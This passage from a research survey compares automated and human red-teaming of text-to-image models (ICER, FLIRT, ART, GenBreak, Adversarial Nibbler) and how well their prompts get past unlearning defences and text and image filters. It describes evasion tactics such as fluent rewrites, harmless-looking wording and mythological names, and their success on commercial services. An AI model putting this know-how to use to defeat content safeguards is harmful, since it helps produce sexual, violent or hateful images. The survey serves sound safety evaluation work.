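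The paper also tests the method on images, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the target and 10,000 prompts from each version of the search. A classifier checked the images for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The version with the curiosity rewards had about the same success rate as ordinary reinforcement learning and produced much more varied prompts. The paper does not specify whether this experiment used the gibberish penalty, and it reports no comparison with and without it. The results are therefore evidence about variety, but provide little evidence about how much requiring fluency weakens attacks.

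### ICER

ICER gets fluent prompts by having a language model, Zephyr-7B, rewrite human-written ones. Its score has no fluency term. For each rewrite, the system gives the model three earlier rewrites as examples, favoring those that have led to success before.

Chin and colleagues measured perplexity over windows of eight tokens. ICER's prompts averaged 820, compared with 3,030 for the original human-written I2P prompts, about 10,800 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 69,880 for Ring-A-Bell. ICER's text was therefore more predictable than the human text. Similarly, Komaei Koma and colleagues found that a gibberish detector flagged BEAP's prompts less often than human ones. ICER's prompts tend to be long, and Stable Diffusion uses only the first 77 tokens, so some of the fluent text may have no effect on the picture.

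#### A stricter definition of success

ICER checks that a harmful image still matches the original request by comparing it with the image the safety-modified model made from the original prompt. The two images need a similarity score of at least 0.7, and the attacker gets three tries.

Under this test, ICER beat all seven rival methods on six safety-modified models, for both nudity and violence. For nudity on ESD, it succeeded on 49% of starting prompts, compared with 33% for P4D and 17% for UnlearnDiffAtk. On AdvUnlearn, the hardest model to attack, ICER succeeded on 18%, P4D on 3% and UnlearnDiffAtk on 4%.

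The similarity requirement accounts for much of ICER's lead over some token searches. In one test, it reduced ICER's success rate from 80% to 57% and that of PEZ, a token search, from 73% to 10%, so the gap between them grew from 7 percentage points to 47. (Chin and colleagues attribute these figures to ESD, but the figures match their results for SLD-MAX.) PEZ often produced harmful images, but they seldom resembled the original. A fluent rewrite can more easily keep the rest of the scene intact.

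The similarity cut-off strongly affects the results. With ESD, ICER's success rate was 67% at a cut-off of 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 2% at 0.9. Chin and colleagues asked 98 people to rate the similarity of harmless image pairs from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.72 at a cut-off of 0.7 and 1.92 at 0.6, which supports their choice of 0.7.

ICER applied the similarity test during its search, while most of the competing methods were tested only afterwards. Chin and colleagues therefore adapted three of those methods to take similarity into account during the search. This did not consistently improve their results, so the difference in timing probably doesn't explain all of ICER's lead.

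#### Where token searches keep up

ICER's advantage was much smaller or absent in some other tests:

| Target | ICER | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84% | 90% | 76% |
| Church, ESD | 53% | 60% | 56% |
| Parachute, ESD | 50% | 54% | 48% |
| Church, AdvUnlearn | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| Parachute, AdvUnlearn | 16% | 14% | 11% |

In the church and parachute tests, developers had removed a harmless object from the model and the search tried to bring it back. The token searches, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, did about as well as ICER with ESD, and ICER had a small lead with AdvUnlearn. Judging by the percentages, the samples were probably very small. ICER's parachute result on AdvUnlearn, for example, is consistent with 3 successes in 19 attempts. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D also had access to the model's internals, which ICER doesn't need, so similar success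 rates don't rule out that fluency weakened the attack.

Chin and colleagues found a similar split when they tried finished prompts on other models. On DALL·E 3, 36% of ICER's prompts worked, compared with 16% for the best token search. On Midjourney, the figures were 41% and 23%. But on the open model Stable Diffusion XL, all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts worked, compared with 94% of P4D's and 87% of ICER's. They think the commercial services' filters caught the unnatural prompts. Each of the 128 ICER prompts had already worked on four safety-modified models, which favours ICER if the rivals' prompts were not selected as strictly.

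ICER's individual prompts also appear to be strong. Chin and colleagues made five images from each successful prompt on four of the safety-modified models. Prompts from competing methods usually produced one or two harmful images, whereas ICER's more often produced three or more.

#### Different tests, different winners

P4D succeeded 62.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues' AutoPrompt experiments but 17.4% in Chin and colleagues' ICER experiments, although both tested it on nudity with SLD-MAX, used I2P prompts and allowed three images. Liu's team filtered out explicit words, Chin's team required similar images, and the two teams used different starting prompts and classifier settings. On violence with Receler, P4D scored 67% and beat AutoPrompt in Liu's experiments, but scored 31% and lost to ICER in Chin's.

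Success rates also vary widely among searches that all produce fluent text. With three fixed examples and one pass through the starting prompts, ICER's language model succeeded on 15% of them against ESD. The same language model reached 24% when it learned from earlier attempts and 49% in a full run of 2,000 rounds. A comparison between one fluent search and one token search can therefore depend more on the quality and length of the searches than on how fluent the prompts are.

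### A test that would isolate the trade-off

A tester who wants to know how much attack strength is lost by favoring fluent prompts should run one search at several values of $\lambda$ and keep everything else the same, including the target model, starting prompts, amount of compute, filter and judge. At $\lambda = 0$, the search must be able to choose any token, or it won't produce gibberish for comparison. The tester should measure the perplexity of the searched text separately from any human text, using a language model that did not guide the search, and report the median. People should also read a sample, because a search can find nonsense that has low perplexity.

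The experiment would need a fairly large set of starting prompts. With 200 of them, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of about 5 points. A ten-point drop would be only two standard errors. Using the same starting prompts at every $\lambda$ would make smaller differences easier to detect.

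If fluent prompts do worse, repeating the sweep with larger search budgets would help show why. They might catch up when the search runs longer, which would mean they are harder to find but just as strong. If the gap remains, the strongest fluent prompts are probably weaker than the strongest gibberish.

Hardy and colleagues ran this kind of sweep on language models, varying ASTPrompter's weight on low perplexity from 0 to 1. But a language model wrote all the attacks, so the sweep did not include an unrestricted token search.

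No published study appears to have tested a full range of values for the fluency weight $\lambda$ on an image model. Du and colleagues came closest when they ran the same search with and without a fluency requirement, which lowered attack success by about ten percentage points. With only two settings, their experiment cannot show whether attack success falls steadily as $\lambda$ increases or drops only when the requirement becomes strict.

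## Experiments in which the wording must also look harmless

A fluent prompt can still openly describe a harmful picture. A text filter may catch such a prompt, and the prompt reveals little about how users get harmful pictures by accident, because anyone who types it probably knows what to expect. Some searches therefore also favour wording that looks harmless.

### FLIRT and the cost of less toxic wording

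In *FLIRT*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) build a feedback loop around GPT-Neo, a small language model. They give the model an instruction and four example prompts written by people, and it writes a new prompt in the same style. The image generator makes one picture from the new prompt, and two classifiers check the picture for nudity and other disturbing content. If either classifier flags it, the new prompt can replace one of the examples. The language model itself never changes, but it gets better examples to imitate as the loop continues.

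The most effective version of FLIRT replaces the weakest example only when the new prompt scores higher. Over 1,000 rounds against Stable Diffusion 1.4, 85.2% of its prompts produced a flagged picture, compared with 33.6% for an earlier method without the feedback loop. The prompts are mostly readable English, but many name the harmful content outright. *ART* excludes FLIRT from its comparison of harmless-looking prompts because it found all of FLIRT's prompts harmful.

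The version of the paper published at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in 2024 includes a test of whether the loop could avoid such wording. Mehrabi and colleagues changed the score of each example prompt $x$ to

$$H(x) + \lambda\,(1 - t(x)),$$

where $H(x)$ is the sum of the two image classifiers' probabilities and $t(x)$ is the prompt's toxicity according to Perspective, a tool made for spotting abusive online comments. They compared $\lambda = 0$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ on standard Stable Diffusion and on four versions that steer the picture away from unsafe content with increasing force:

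| Model | Toxic prompts, $\lambda=0$ | Toxic prompts, $\lambda=0.5$ | Success, $\lambda=0$ | Success, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.7% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 53.6% |
| Weak steering | 43.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Medium | 11.5% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| Strong | 1.2% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| Maximum | 18.8% | 1.8% | 36.2% | 21.6% |

On the standard model, requiring less toxic wording lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points. The other rows are harder to interpret. Success rose with weak steering and fell by 17 points with strong steering. Under strong steering, the search had already produced hardly any toxic prompts, so their removal can't explain the fall.

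Chance may explain some of this. Each row uses only one set of starting examples, and the loop can raise a run's success rate by finding one effective prompt and repeating it. In a run with a different language model, 86.6% of 1,000 prompts succeeded, but only 3.9% of the prompts were distinct. Mehrabi and colleagues do not report how many prompts were distinct in the low-toxicity runs.

Perspective is also an odd choice for scoring image prompts. It may give a calm description of a gory scene a low toxicity score because the description insults nobody. And because the experiment had no text filter, it measures only the loss in attack success from less toxic wording, not any benefit in getting past such a filter. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter checks only the picture, and the explicit prompts still succeeded 86.3% of the time with it on.

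### ART's writer, guide and judges

FLIRT penalizes toxic wording, whereas ART trains its language model on prompts that already look harmless. ART's developers started with gallery prompts whose pictures a detector had flagged, then removed every prompt that any of three text classifiers flagged. This left 8,183 distinct prompts.

They used this collection to train two models, a writer and a guide. A search starts with the prompt "a pic of a cat", a harmful category such as violence, and some keywords. The writer, based on Llama 2, rewrites the prompt to fit the category. After the image model draws a picture from the new prompt, the guide, which can read pictures, suggests changes to bring the picture closer to the category, and the writer rewrites the prompt again. After 50 rounds, a group of judge models checks every prompt and picture.

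*ART* counts a prompt as safe if none of four text classifiers flags it. Three of these classifiers also filtered the training data, so the model that writes the prompts learned from text they had passed. The fourth, Llama Guard 2, is a more independent check. It flagged only 43 of the 1,785 prompts that ART wrote for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the prompts' harmless appearance is not entirely a result of that filtering.

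The developers generated five pictures from each safe prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of six image detectors flagged at least one picture. They ran the same test on ordinary photo captions and on prompts from two other systems, curiosity-driven red teaming and Groot. Groot rewrites openly harmful prompts to make them look harmless.

| Prompts | Safe | Success, all prompts | Success, safe prompts |
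|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 87.6% | 56.3% | 64.2% |
| Curiosity-driven | 90.6% | 44.3% | 48.9% |
| Groot | 43.7% | 30.3% | 69.3% |
| Photo captions | 97.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |

ART's lead over Groot comes entirely from the text classifiers. Among prompts that all four classifiers accepted, Groot did slightly better, although only 101 of its prompts passed all four. ART's developers took Groot's prompts from the Groot paper, where they were designed for DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, so the prompts were not adapted to Stable Diffusion.

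### From five pictures to one

ART's 56.25% is a rate per prompt, with five chances each. If every prompt had the same probability $p$ of producing a flagged picture, then

$$1-(1-p)^5 = 0.5625, \qquad p = 1 - 0.4375^{1/5} \approx 0.15.$$

A success rate of 56% per prompt therefore corresponds to about 15% per picture, and the captions' 6.27% corresponds to about 1.3%. The captions describe everyday photographs, and the developers attribute most of the flagged pictures from them to sensitive detectors, so the test's false-positive rate is roughly 1.3%. ART's rate per picture is about twelve times as high.

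The prompts are not all alike, however, and differences between them raise the rate per picture. In the extreme case, 56.25% of the prompts would produce a flagged picture every time and the rest never would, and the rate per picture would also be 56.25%. The detectors' own counts help here. ART's 1,563 safe prompts gave 7,815 pictures, and the captions' 248 safe prompts gave 1,240:

| Detector | ART pictures flagged | Caption pictures flagged |
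|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 20.7% | 1.0% |
| Q16, retrained | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Multi-headed detector | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| Sexual-content detector 2 | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Sexual-content detector 1 | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Q16 alone flagged 20.7% of the pictures from safe prompts. If every safe prompt were equally likely to produce a flagged picture, their 64.2% success rate would imply that all six detectors combined flagged only 18.6% of the pictures. Some prompts must therefore produce flagged pictures repeatedly, while others rarely do.

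The table also shows how much the result depends on the detector. Some of the gap arises because the detectors cover different kinds of content, and a detector of sexual content should ignore a battlefield. But Q16 may also flag fairly mild pictures. *ART* explains that violence and illegal activity were easy categories because pictures could qualify by showing guns, wars or ruins.

### GenBreak's reward

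*GenBreak*, which appeared in 2025 and at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, starts from a complaint about earlier searches. Some produced very harmful pictures with prompts that filters easily block, while others got past the filters but produced nothing very harmful. GenBreak trains a small language model to do both at once, by reinforcement learning against an open image model. Its reward is a weighted sum of several terms:

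- how harmful the picture is, averaged over two or three image classifiers;
- whether the prompt and picture pass a set of filters;
- whether the prompt avoids a list of sensitive words;
- how much the prompts and pictures differ from earlier ones;
- penalties for gibberish and misused symbols.

GenBreak multiplies the signal for passing filters by the signal for harm, so a prompt that passes but produces a harmless picture earns little. If passing filters were rewarded on its own, the search could score well by writing only harmless prompts.

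After long training, the reward for variety led the language model to misuse punctuation, because a prompt with scattered symbols counts as different text even if it asks for the same thing. For example, "A teapot on a table" and "A teapot?; on - a table!!" would count as two discoveries. GenBreak already used madhurjindal's gibberish detector as a penalty, but the detector did not reliably recognize this kind of nonsense. GenBreak therefore added a fixed rule that penalizes runs of punctuation marks, unusual characters, and prompts with too many marks for their number of words. The rule sensibly leaves commas out of the count, since they are common in image prompts.

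#### Harmless wording without weaker pictures

On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, *GenBreak* compared its prompts with those of ART and curiosity-driven red teaming. The test used two text classifiers, an image filter and one picture per prompt. A picture counted as harmful if the image classifiers gave it an average score above 0.5.

| Content | Search | Average harm score | Passed and harmful | Also without listed words |
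|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | GenBreak | 0.90 | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Nudity | Curiosity-driven | 0.85 | 25.2% | 0% |
| Nudity | ART | 0.07 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Violence | GenBreak | 0.93 | 89.5% | 84.5% |
| Violence | Curiosity-driven | 0.92 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Violence | ART | 0.18 | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Hate | GenBreak | 0.94 | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| Hate | Curiosity-driven | 0.89 | 86.7% | 0% |
| Hate | ART | 0.06 | 4.6% | 2.6% |

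The average harm score does not account for the filters, so it shows how harmful the image model's pictures were for each kind of wording. GenBreak's pictures scored at least as high as those from the explicit, curiosity-driven prompts in all three categories. Harmless-looking wording did not weaken the attack here, unlike in FLIRT's result on standard Stable Diffusion.

The searches differ greatly, which may explain the contrast. FLIRT only changes the examples that its language model imitates. GenBreak first trains its model on successful attacks from an earlier round, then retrains it for each type of content and each target, which took about 60 hours on average. A more capable search may find strong harmless-looking prompts that a simpler one misses. But the initial training also gave GenBreak a head start over the curiosity-driven search, so the table does not isolate the effect of the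 wording.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rarely produced nudity unless the prompt contained sensitive words, so the developers multiplied the weight on avoiding those words by five. The resulting prompts were strong but much alike. Their diversity of meaning, which is higher when prompts are less similar, was 0.19, compared with 0.56 for violence and 0.60 for hate. A success rate doesn't measure this, because 100 versions of one idea count the same as 100 different ideas.

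The curiosity-driven method's prompts are explicit in GenBreak's test, but in ART's test 90.6% of its prompts passed as safe. GenBreak retrained the method from a language model that had learned to write openly harmful prompts, whereas ART used the method's published code. The method does not reward harmless wording, so how explicit its prompts are probably depends heavily on the starting model.

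### When harmless wording pays

The comparison on commercial services shows what an attacker gains from harmless wording. GenBreak's developers took 100 prompts per category from each search, all found on open models, and tried each prompt once. On Leonardo.Ai, the results for nudity were:

| Search | Passed the filters | Passed and harmful |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 89% | 6% |
| Curiosity-driven | 2% | At most 2% |
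| GenBreak | 80% | 70% |

ART's prompts passed the filters most often, but only about 7% of those that passed produced a harmful image, compared with 88% for GenBreak. The curiosity-driven prompts may have been just as strong against the image model, but the filters stopped nearly all of them.

The ranking differed for hateful pictures on fal.ai. Nearly everything passed the filters, and the explicit, curiosity-driven prompts succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 75% for GenBreak's. With 100 prompts each, this difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Where the filters block little, avoiding explicit words doesn't help an attacker and can make the prompt weaker.

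It would not take a very strict filter to reverse that result. Suppose a new filter on fal.ai blocked one in five of the explicit prompts at random and none of GenBreak's. The explicit prompts would then succeed 72% of the time and GenBreak's 75%. In general, harmless wording pays when

$$\frac{\text{pass rate of explicit prompts}}{\text{pass rate of harmless-looking prompts}} < \frac{\text{harm rate of harmless-looking prompts}}{\text{harm rate of explicit prompts}},$$

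where the harm rates count only pictures that pass. On fal.ai, the right-hand side is about $0.75/0.90$, or 0.83. On Leonardo.Ai, the left-hand side is $0.02/0.80$, or 0.025, so harmless wording would pay even if it made prompts many times weaker.

The two cases differ in content as well as service. A company may filter nudity strictly and hate hardly at all, which is roughly what the filters in the Stable Diffusion 3 test did. They let through harmful pictures from 86.7% of the curiosity-driven hate prompts but only 1.4% of the violent ones. An attacker would therefore choose different wording for different content, even on one service. These companies may also have changed their filters since the 2025 tests. The later version of *GenBreak* adds nudity tests on Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, where its prompts again did better than those of competing methods.

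### Why ART scored 56% in one test and 6% in another

ART succeeded with 56% of its prompts in its developers' test but 6% in GenBreak's test on Leonardo.Ai. Filtering accounts for little of the gap, because 89% of ART's prompts passed the filters.

Most of the difference comes from how success is defined. Judging one picture instead of five reduces the 56% success rate to around 15% or 20%. ART also requires only one of six detectors to flag a picture, while GenBreak requires the average score across several classifiers to exceed 0.5, which no single classifier can achieve alone.

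The 56% figure also covers seven kinds of content, while the 6% is for nudity only. ART's 203 safe prompts for sexual content gave 1,015 pictures, and each of the six detectors flagged between 4.9% and 11.6% of them. With one picture per prompt and one detector, ART's own data therefore give a success rate close to the 6% that GenBreak's developers found. The two results do not conflict, though their agreement may be partly luck, because Leonardo.Ai uses different image models and the prompts came from searches on other targets.

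For someone who receives one picture per request, the lower figures are the relevant ones, though they are still not accidental harm rates.

### Harmless to a classifier and harmless to a reader

For sexual content, ART's writer often used names from Greek mythology and the Bible. The text classifiers did not flag them because the names themselves are not indecent. GenBreak's search, which used a different language model and target, also produced mythological names.

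Whether a reader would call such a prompt harmless depends on what that reader knows. Painters have shown certain goddesses nude for centuries, so an image model trained on captioned paintings will tend to do the same. An art student who names one of these goddesses would expect a nude, but a child doing homework on Greek myths might not. The same image could be an accident for the child, an ordinary result for the student, and deliberate misuse by someone who picked the name to get past a filter. A text classifier given only the prompt can't distinguish these cases.

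Other prompts that passed are less harmless. One that *ART* presents as a success asks for a realistic photograph of two named pop stars fighting. It contains no obscene or abusive words, but many readers would object to a request for a fake picture of real people fighting. Classifying the prompt as safe makes the image model look more prone to unprompted harm than it is, because the prompt explicitly asks for the fight.

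Classifiers and word lists also flag harmless text. ART's text classifiers flagged seven of the 255 photo captions. They also flagged 58 of 255 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, whose contestants were trying to write prompts that looked safe, though some of those prompts may not have looked safe. GenBreak's list of sensitive words includes "chest" and "sword", so a request for a pirate's treasure chest would not count as clean.

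Even the image detectors reflect particular people's judgements. According to *ART*, the people who labelled Q16's training data were mostly North American, while three researchers from Asia labelled the data for its retrained version and for the multi-headed detector. *ART* uses all of these detectors to catch as many kinds of harm as possible, so a success means only that at least one of them flagged the image.

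A better test of harmless wording would be to show people the prompt without the picture and ask what they expect to see. They would need to answer before seeing the picture, because it can make the prompt seem suggestive in hindsight. If most of them predict the harmful content, the image model has followed an indirect request. If few do, the prompt is much better evidence that a user could get such a picture by accident.

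## Prompts written and judged by people

In the Adversarial Nibbler contest, people searched for prompts that look harmless but produce harmful images, the same kind of prompts that the programs ART and GenBreak try to find. Professional raters then judged the results, so the contest shows whether other people agree that such prompts look harmless.

### A search carried out by people

In the contest's first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something, according to Quaye and colleagues. Judging by visits to the contest's website, more than half were in North America, and no prompt writers were in Africa. The organisers recruited mainly among academics, who could win a place on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish.

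A contestant typed a prompt, looked at up to twelve images, and either tried again or submitted the prompt with one harmful image. A search program runs the same loop, with a language model and a classifier in place of the person. Five raters judged each submission. Each rater who called the prompt safe and the image unsafe added 0.2 points to the contestant's score, and contestants with varied prompts earned a bonus.

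Contestants tried about 12,000 distinct prompts and submitted 1,241 of them, in 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One contestant tried about 7,000 prompts and supplied more than a third of the pairs. In some analyses, Quaye and colleagues used only a sample of this person's work to keep it from dominating the results.

All of these people were trying to make the models fail, so their prompts, though human-written, are not a sample of ordinary use. The bonus for variety also gave them a reason to avoid obvious requests. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, argue that the contest still helps protect well-intentioned users, because someone can write such a prompt without wanting a harmful image. Contestants can find faults that would also affect innocent users, but the contest cannot show how many of those users would encounter them.

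One advantage of the published data over most automated searches is that they include attempts contestants never submitted. Someone with a log of ordinary prompts could therefore use a classifier to estimate importance weights for the contestants' attempts.

### Tricks and innocent requests

Parrish and colleagues (2023) set out the original plan for the contest in an earlier paper, also called *Adversarial Nibbler*. Before typing, contestants would choose between "subversive" prompts, which try to fool a filter, and "benign" ones, which are safe requests that go wrong. This distinction is close to the one between deliberate misuse and accidental harm. The contest that ran appears to have dropped the choice, but it kept a question about what kind of attack, if any, each prompt used.

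Contestants answered "no concrete attack" for 50% of their submissions, but at least three of the five raters gave that answer for 23%. Contestants reported coded language in 10% of submissions, while a majority of raters saw it in 22%.

People often disagree about whether a prompt contains a trick. Contestants know their own intentions better than raters do, but a contestant who has spent an hour hunting for failures may stop noticing that a phrase is suggestive. A researcher who wanted to keep only the innocent prompts from this collection would get very different sets depending on whom they asked.

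### What the raters accepted

A majority of raters judged the prompt safe in 52% of submissions. A majority judged the image safe in 29%, although a contestant had picked every one of those images as harmful. In about 470 submissions, or 31% (calculated from the published breakdown), a majority judged the prompt safe but not the image. Only these submissions clearly met the contest's own definition of success.

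Agreement also depended heavily on the type of harm. The table counts the submissions in which contestants and raters saw each type:

| Harm in the image | Contestants | At least one rater | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

If success required a majority of raters, nearly all of the stereotypes would disappear from the results. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their raters were probably less diverse than the contestants. The design may also have contributed, because a contestant saw up to twelve images but a rater saw only the one submitted. A contestant could notice that all twelve pictures of a surgeon showed a man, while a rater had no other pictures to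 compare.

The order of the questions could have affected the ratings of the prompts. Raters saw each prompt together with its image, judged the image first, and then judged the prompt with the image still in view. A prompt can easily seem suggestive to someone who has just seen the image it produced.

The results fit this explanation. Among prompts that most raters called safe, 60% had an unsafe image, compared with 82% of the other prompts. The pattern was reversed for the text classifiers, which never saw the images. Of the prompts they passed, 74% had an unsafe image, compared with 60% of those they flagged. This doesn't prove that hindsight influenced the raters, because people may simply be better than the classifiers at spotting a suggestive prompt. Showing some raters only the prompt would show whether it did.

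### Where people and classifiers disagree

Quaye and colleagues compared the raters' majority view of each prompt with three automatic labels. One combined five private text classifiers and flagged a prompt if any of them did. The others came from Perspective, a tool for spotting abusive comments, and a classifier trained on Reddit posts. The raters did not reach a majority for "safe" on about 48% of prompts.

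| Automatic label | Prompts flagged | Disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Five private classifiers | 23% | 41% |
| Perspective | 0.3% | 48% |
| Reddit classifier | 54% | 44% |

These are poor results. A program that called every prompt safe would disagree with people 48% of the time, and Perspective did almost exactly that. The Reddit classifier flagged about as many prompts as people did, but often different ones.

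A combination of seven private classifiers differed from people's judgments on only 14% of images. In most of those cases, people considered the image unsafe but the classifiers passed it.

This matters for automated searches such as ART, which counts a prompt as harmless if no text classifier flags it. In Nibbler, 43% of the prompts that passed the private classifiers were not rated safe by people. The figure could be lower for ART's prompts, or if the raters had not seen the images, but it suggests that people would question many of the prompts that classifiers count as harmless.

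### Contestants in Africa and India

The organisers ran a second round, aimed at sub-Saharan Africa, from October 2023 to January 2024. They held events in Ghana and Nigeria and set themed challenges, including one for prompts in local languages. Aroyo and Smith-Loud report that 83 of the 111 participants came from 14 countries in the region, and that the round added about 3,000 examples. Only 127 of 3,716 prompts (3%) used African languages such as Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Hausa. One was "Mtoto wa Kiafrika", Swahili for "African child".

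Some participants objected to an image of a cat's eye generated from a Pidgin English prompt. They thought it could frighten children or superstitious people, because cats are associated with witchcraft in their culture. An image classifier would probably not flag it. The probability that a prompt harms its user therefore depends partly on who the user is, and a single harm rate for everyone hides this.

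Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *Going PLACES*, working with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab to collect 26,139 prompt-image pairs from more than 500 people. Participants first attended workshops that steered them towards harmless-looking prompts, then used the same kind of interface as in Nibbler. Local supervisors checked their submissions.

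Many of the resulting prompts look like things people would type anyway. For "Diwali", a model drew scenes from Holi, a different festival. For "Goddess Saraswati", it replaced her traditional instrument, the veena, with a guitar. When a participant asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect, the model showed a child shaking an elderly person's hand, but the participant expected the child to touch the elder's feet. These prompts are fluent, look harmless and are quite plausibly typical, but the users did not want the images they produced. The harm is much milder than in most automated searches, though some participants found inaccurate pictures of deities offensive.

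The collection still does not represent ordinary use. The universities paid participants or gave them other rewards, and some participants had weekly quotas. Rastogi and colleagues also encouraged longer, more complex prompts and gave supervisors examples of repetitive ones to avoid, and common requests might well count as repetitive.

#### Mixed languages

About a fifth of the prompts mixed languages within a sentence, as many people in these regions do when they speak. Because fluency, like harmlessness, depends on the reader, such a prompt can be natural to its writer and still get a bad score from a gibberish detector trained on English.

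Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether mixed-language prompts get past text filters. They translated the non-English words into English and compared the two versions:

| Filter | Flagged only in English | Flagged only when mixed | Flagged in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.1% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Perspective | 5.3% | 5.0% | 15.7% |

They emphasize the first column, noting that ShieldGemma missed 39% of the prompts it flagged in English. But the second column is nearly as large. Perspective flagged 20.9% of the English versions and 20.6% of the mixed ones, so mixing languages changed which prompts the filter caught far more than how many. An attacker could still benefit by keeping only the versions that pass. An ordinary bilingual user would gain little on average and would sometimes have a harmless prompt blocked. For example, one filter flagged a request for a man holding a rope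 only in its mixed version.

### Twenty-eight machine versions of each human prompt

Contests are slow and expensive, so *From Seed to Harvest* tests whether language models can use contest prompts to write many more. It starts with 1,000 Nibbler prompts, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence, and sorts contestants' methods into seven strategies, such as vague wording, double meanings and changes of place. Four language models each wrote five versions of every prompt for every strategy. From each group of 20, a program kept four that differed as much as possible, giving 28 versions of each original. The language models refused some requests, which left 27,650 new prompts.

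Two simpler methods served as comparisons. In one, the language models saw a human prompt but no strategy, and in the other a strategy but no human prompt. The table gives the share of images that each of three detectors flagged:

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Machine, from human prompts only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
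| Machine, from strategies only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Machine, from both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

*From Seed to Harvest* describes the full method's success rates as comparable to those of the human prompts. They are clearly lower on two of the three detectors, and the third result, 36.3% on Stable Diffusion's filter, is hard to believe. An appendix reports that the filter flagged 2.6%, 8.9% and 8.0% of the images from three image models. The remaining models reportedly performed almost identically to models in that list, so the average could not reach 36.3%. The appendix's NudeNet rates, from 37.6% to 51.3%, are all higher than the 30.8% in the main table.

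The comparison also favours the human prompts. Contestants had picked their images as harmful from as many as twelve, while the machine prompts got one image from each model with no selection. Picking from twelve images can make a weak prompt look strong, so if the machine prompts did match the human rates, they would probably be stronger. A fair test would generate new images from both sets in the same way.

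#### More places, but not necessarily more ideas

The project measured diversity by counting the places, nationalities and religious or political groups that the prompts name. The human prompts named 58 and the full machine set named 535. It also calculated the entropy of these names,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of mentions that go to name $i$. Entropy is higher when there are more names and when the prompts use them more evenly. The human prompts scored 5.28, which is what 39 equally common names would give. The machine prompts scored 7.48, equivalent to 178 equally common names.

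The machine set names more places and groups partly because it is nearly 28 times as large and because one of the seven strategies is to change or add a place. The 1,050 prompts written from strategies alone make a fairer comparison on size. They named 130 places and groups, still more than twice as many as the human prompts, so language models do seem to spread their prompts over more of the world. But this count can overstate variety, since "a teapot in Peru" and "a teapot in Norway" would add two names to it with hardly any new ideas.

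#### Whether the human style survived

*From Seed to Harvest* criticizes automated prompts for their mechanical style and states that its own prompts preserve the characteristics of those written by people. It reports no style measurements or reader ratings to support this.

The printed examples vary a lot in how natural they sound. Some of the vague versions, such as "Scuffle", are a word or two long, and anyone might type them. The negation versions often list things absent from the picture. For a teapot, that would be something like "a table with no teapot on it, and nobody pouring tea", which is grammatical but an odd way to request a picture. Other examples put people of two unrelated nationalities in a third, distant country, or replace plain words with stiff euphemisms.

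The project classifies vagueness as the only one of its seven strategies that occurs often, and describes two others, coded language and visual similarity, as found mostly in adversarial prompts. Each strategy supplied about a seventh of the new prompts, so by the project's own judgement about two-sevenths of them use methods that ordinary users seldom would.

### Nobody has asked the typicality question

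No study was found in which people rated whether an ordinary user would type a discovered image prompt. Nibbler's raters instead judged safety, the three raters in Ma and colleagues' study judged whether an attack had succeeded, and the 98 people in Chin and colleagues' study compared pictures.

Researchers who want their prompts to seem natural to people still tend to measure naturalness with software. In *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025) want prompts that human examiners would find hard to detect, but they score naturalness by perplexity. Their prompts averaged 658 under GPT-2, compared with 1,003 for the next best method, and 824 compared with 1,327 under a second language model, Flan-T5-Small. The ranking was the same under both models, but perplexity does not measure human judgment. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some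 of their prompts contain broken words such as "consist e d", which any reader would notice.

### A blind test of realism

A direct test would mix discovered prompts with prompts from a real user log, hide where each came from, and ask raters which ones a person would type to get an ordinary picture. Raters should not see the images, since those could reveal which prompts were discovered. They should also use the image generator themselves, because someone who has never used Stable Diffusion may think "4k, octane render" is nonsense. Raters may also not recognize some subjects, such as the name of a local dance in Karnataka if they have never been there.

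If raters judge prompts one at a time, the logged prompts provide the baseline, since people type many odd prompts that raters may reject. For example, if raters accept 50% of the discovered prompts and 70% of the logged ones, the gap is 20 points, rather than the 50 points implied by a baseline of 100%.

A paired version is easier to interpret. Each rater sees one discovered prompt and one logged prompt, in random order, and picks the one that an ordinary user would be more likely to type. Picking the logged prompt counts as correct, and a rater who cannot tell the difference will be correct 50% of the time. If a share $f$ of the discovered prompts are obviously artificial and the rest are indistinguishable from real ones, the expected score is

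$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}.$$

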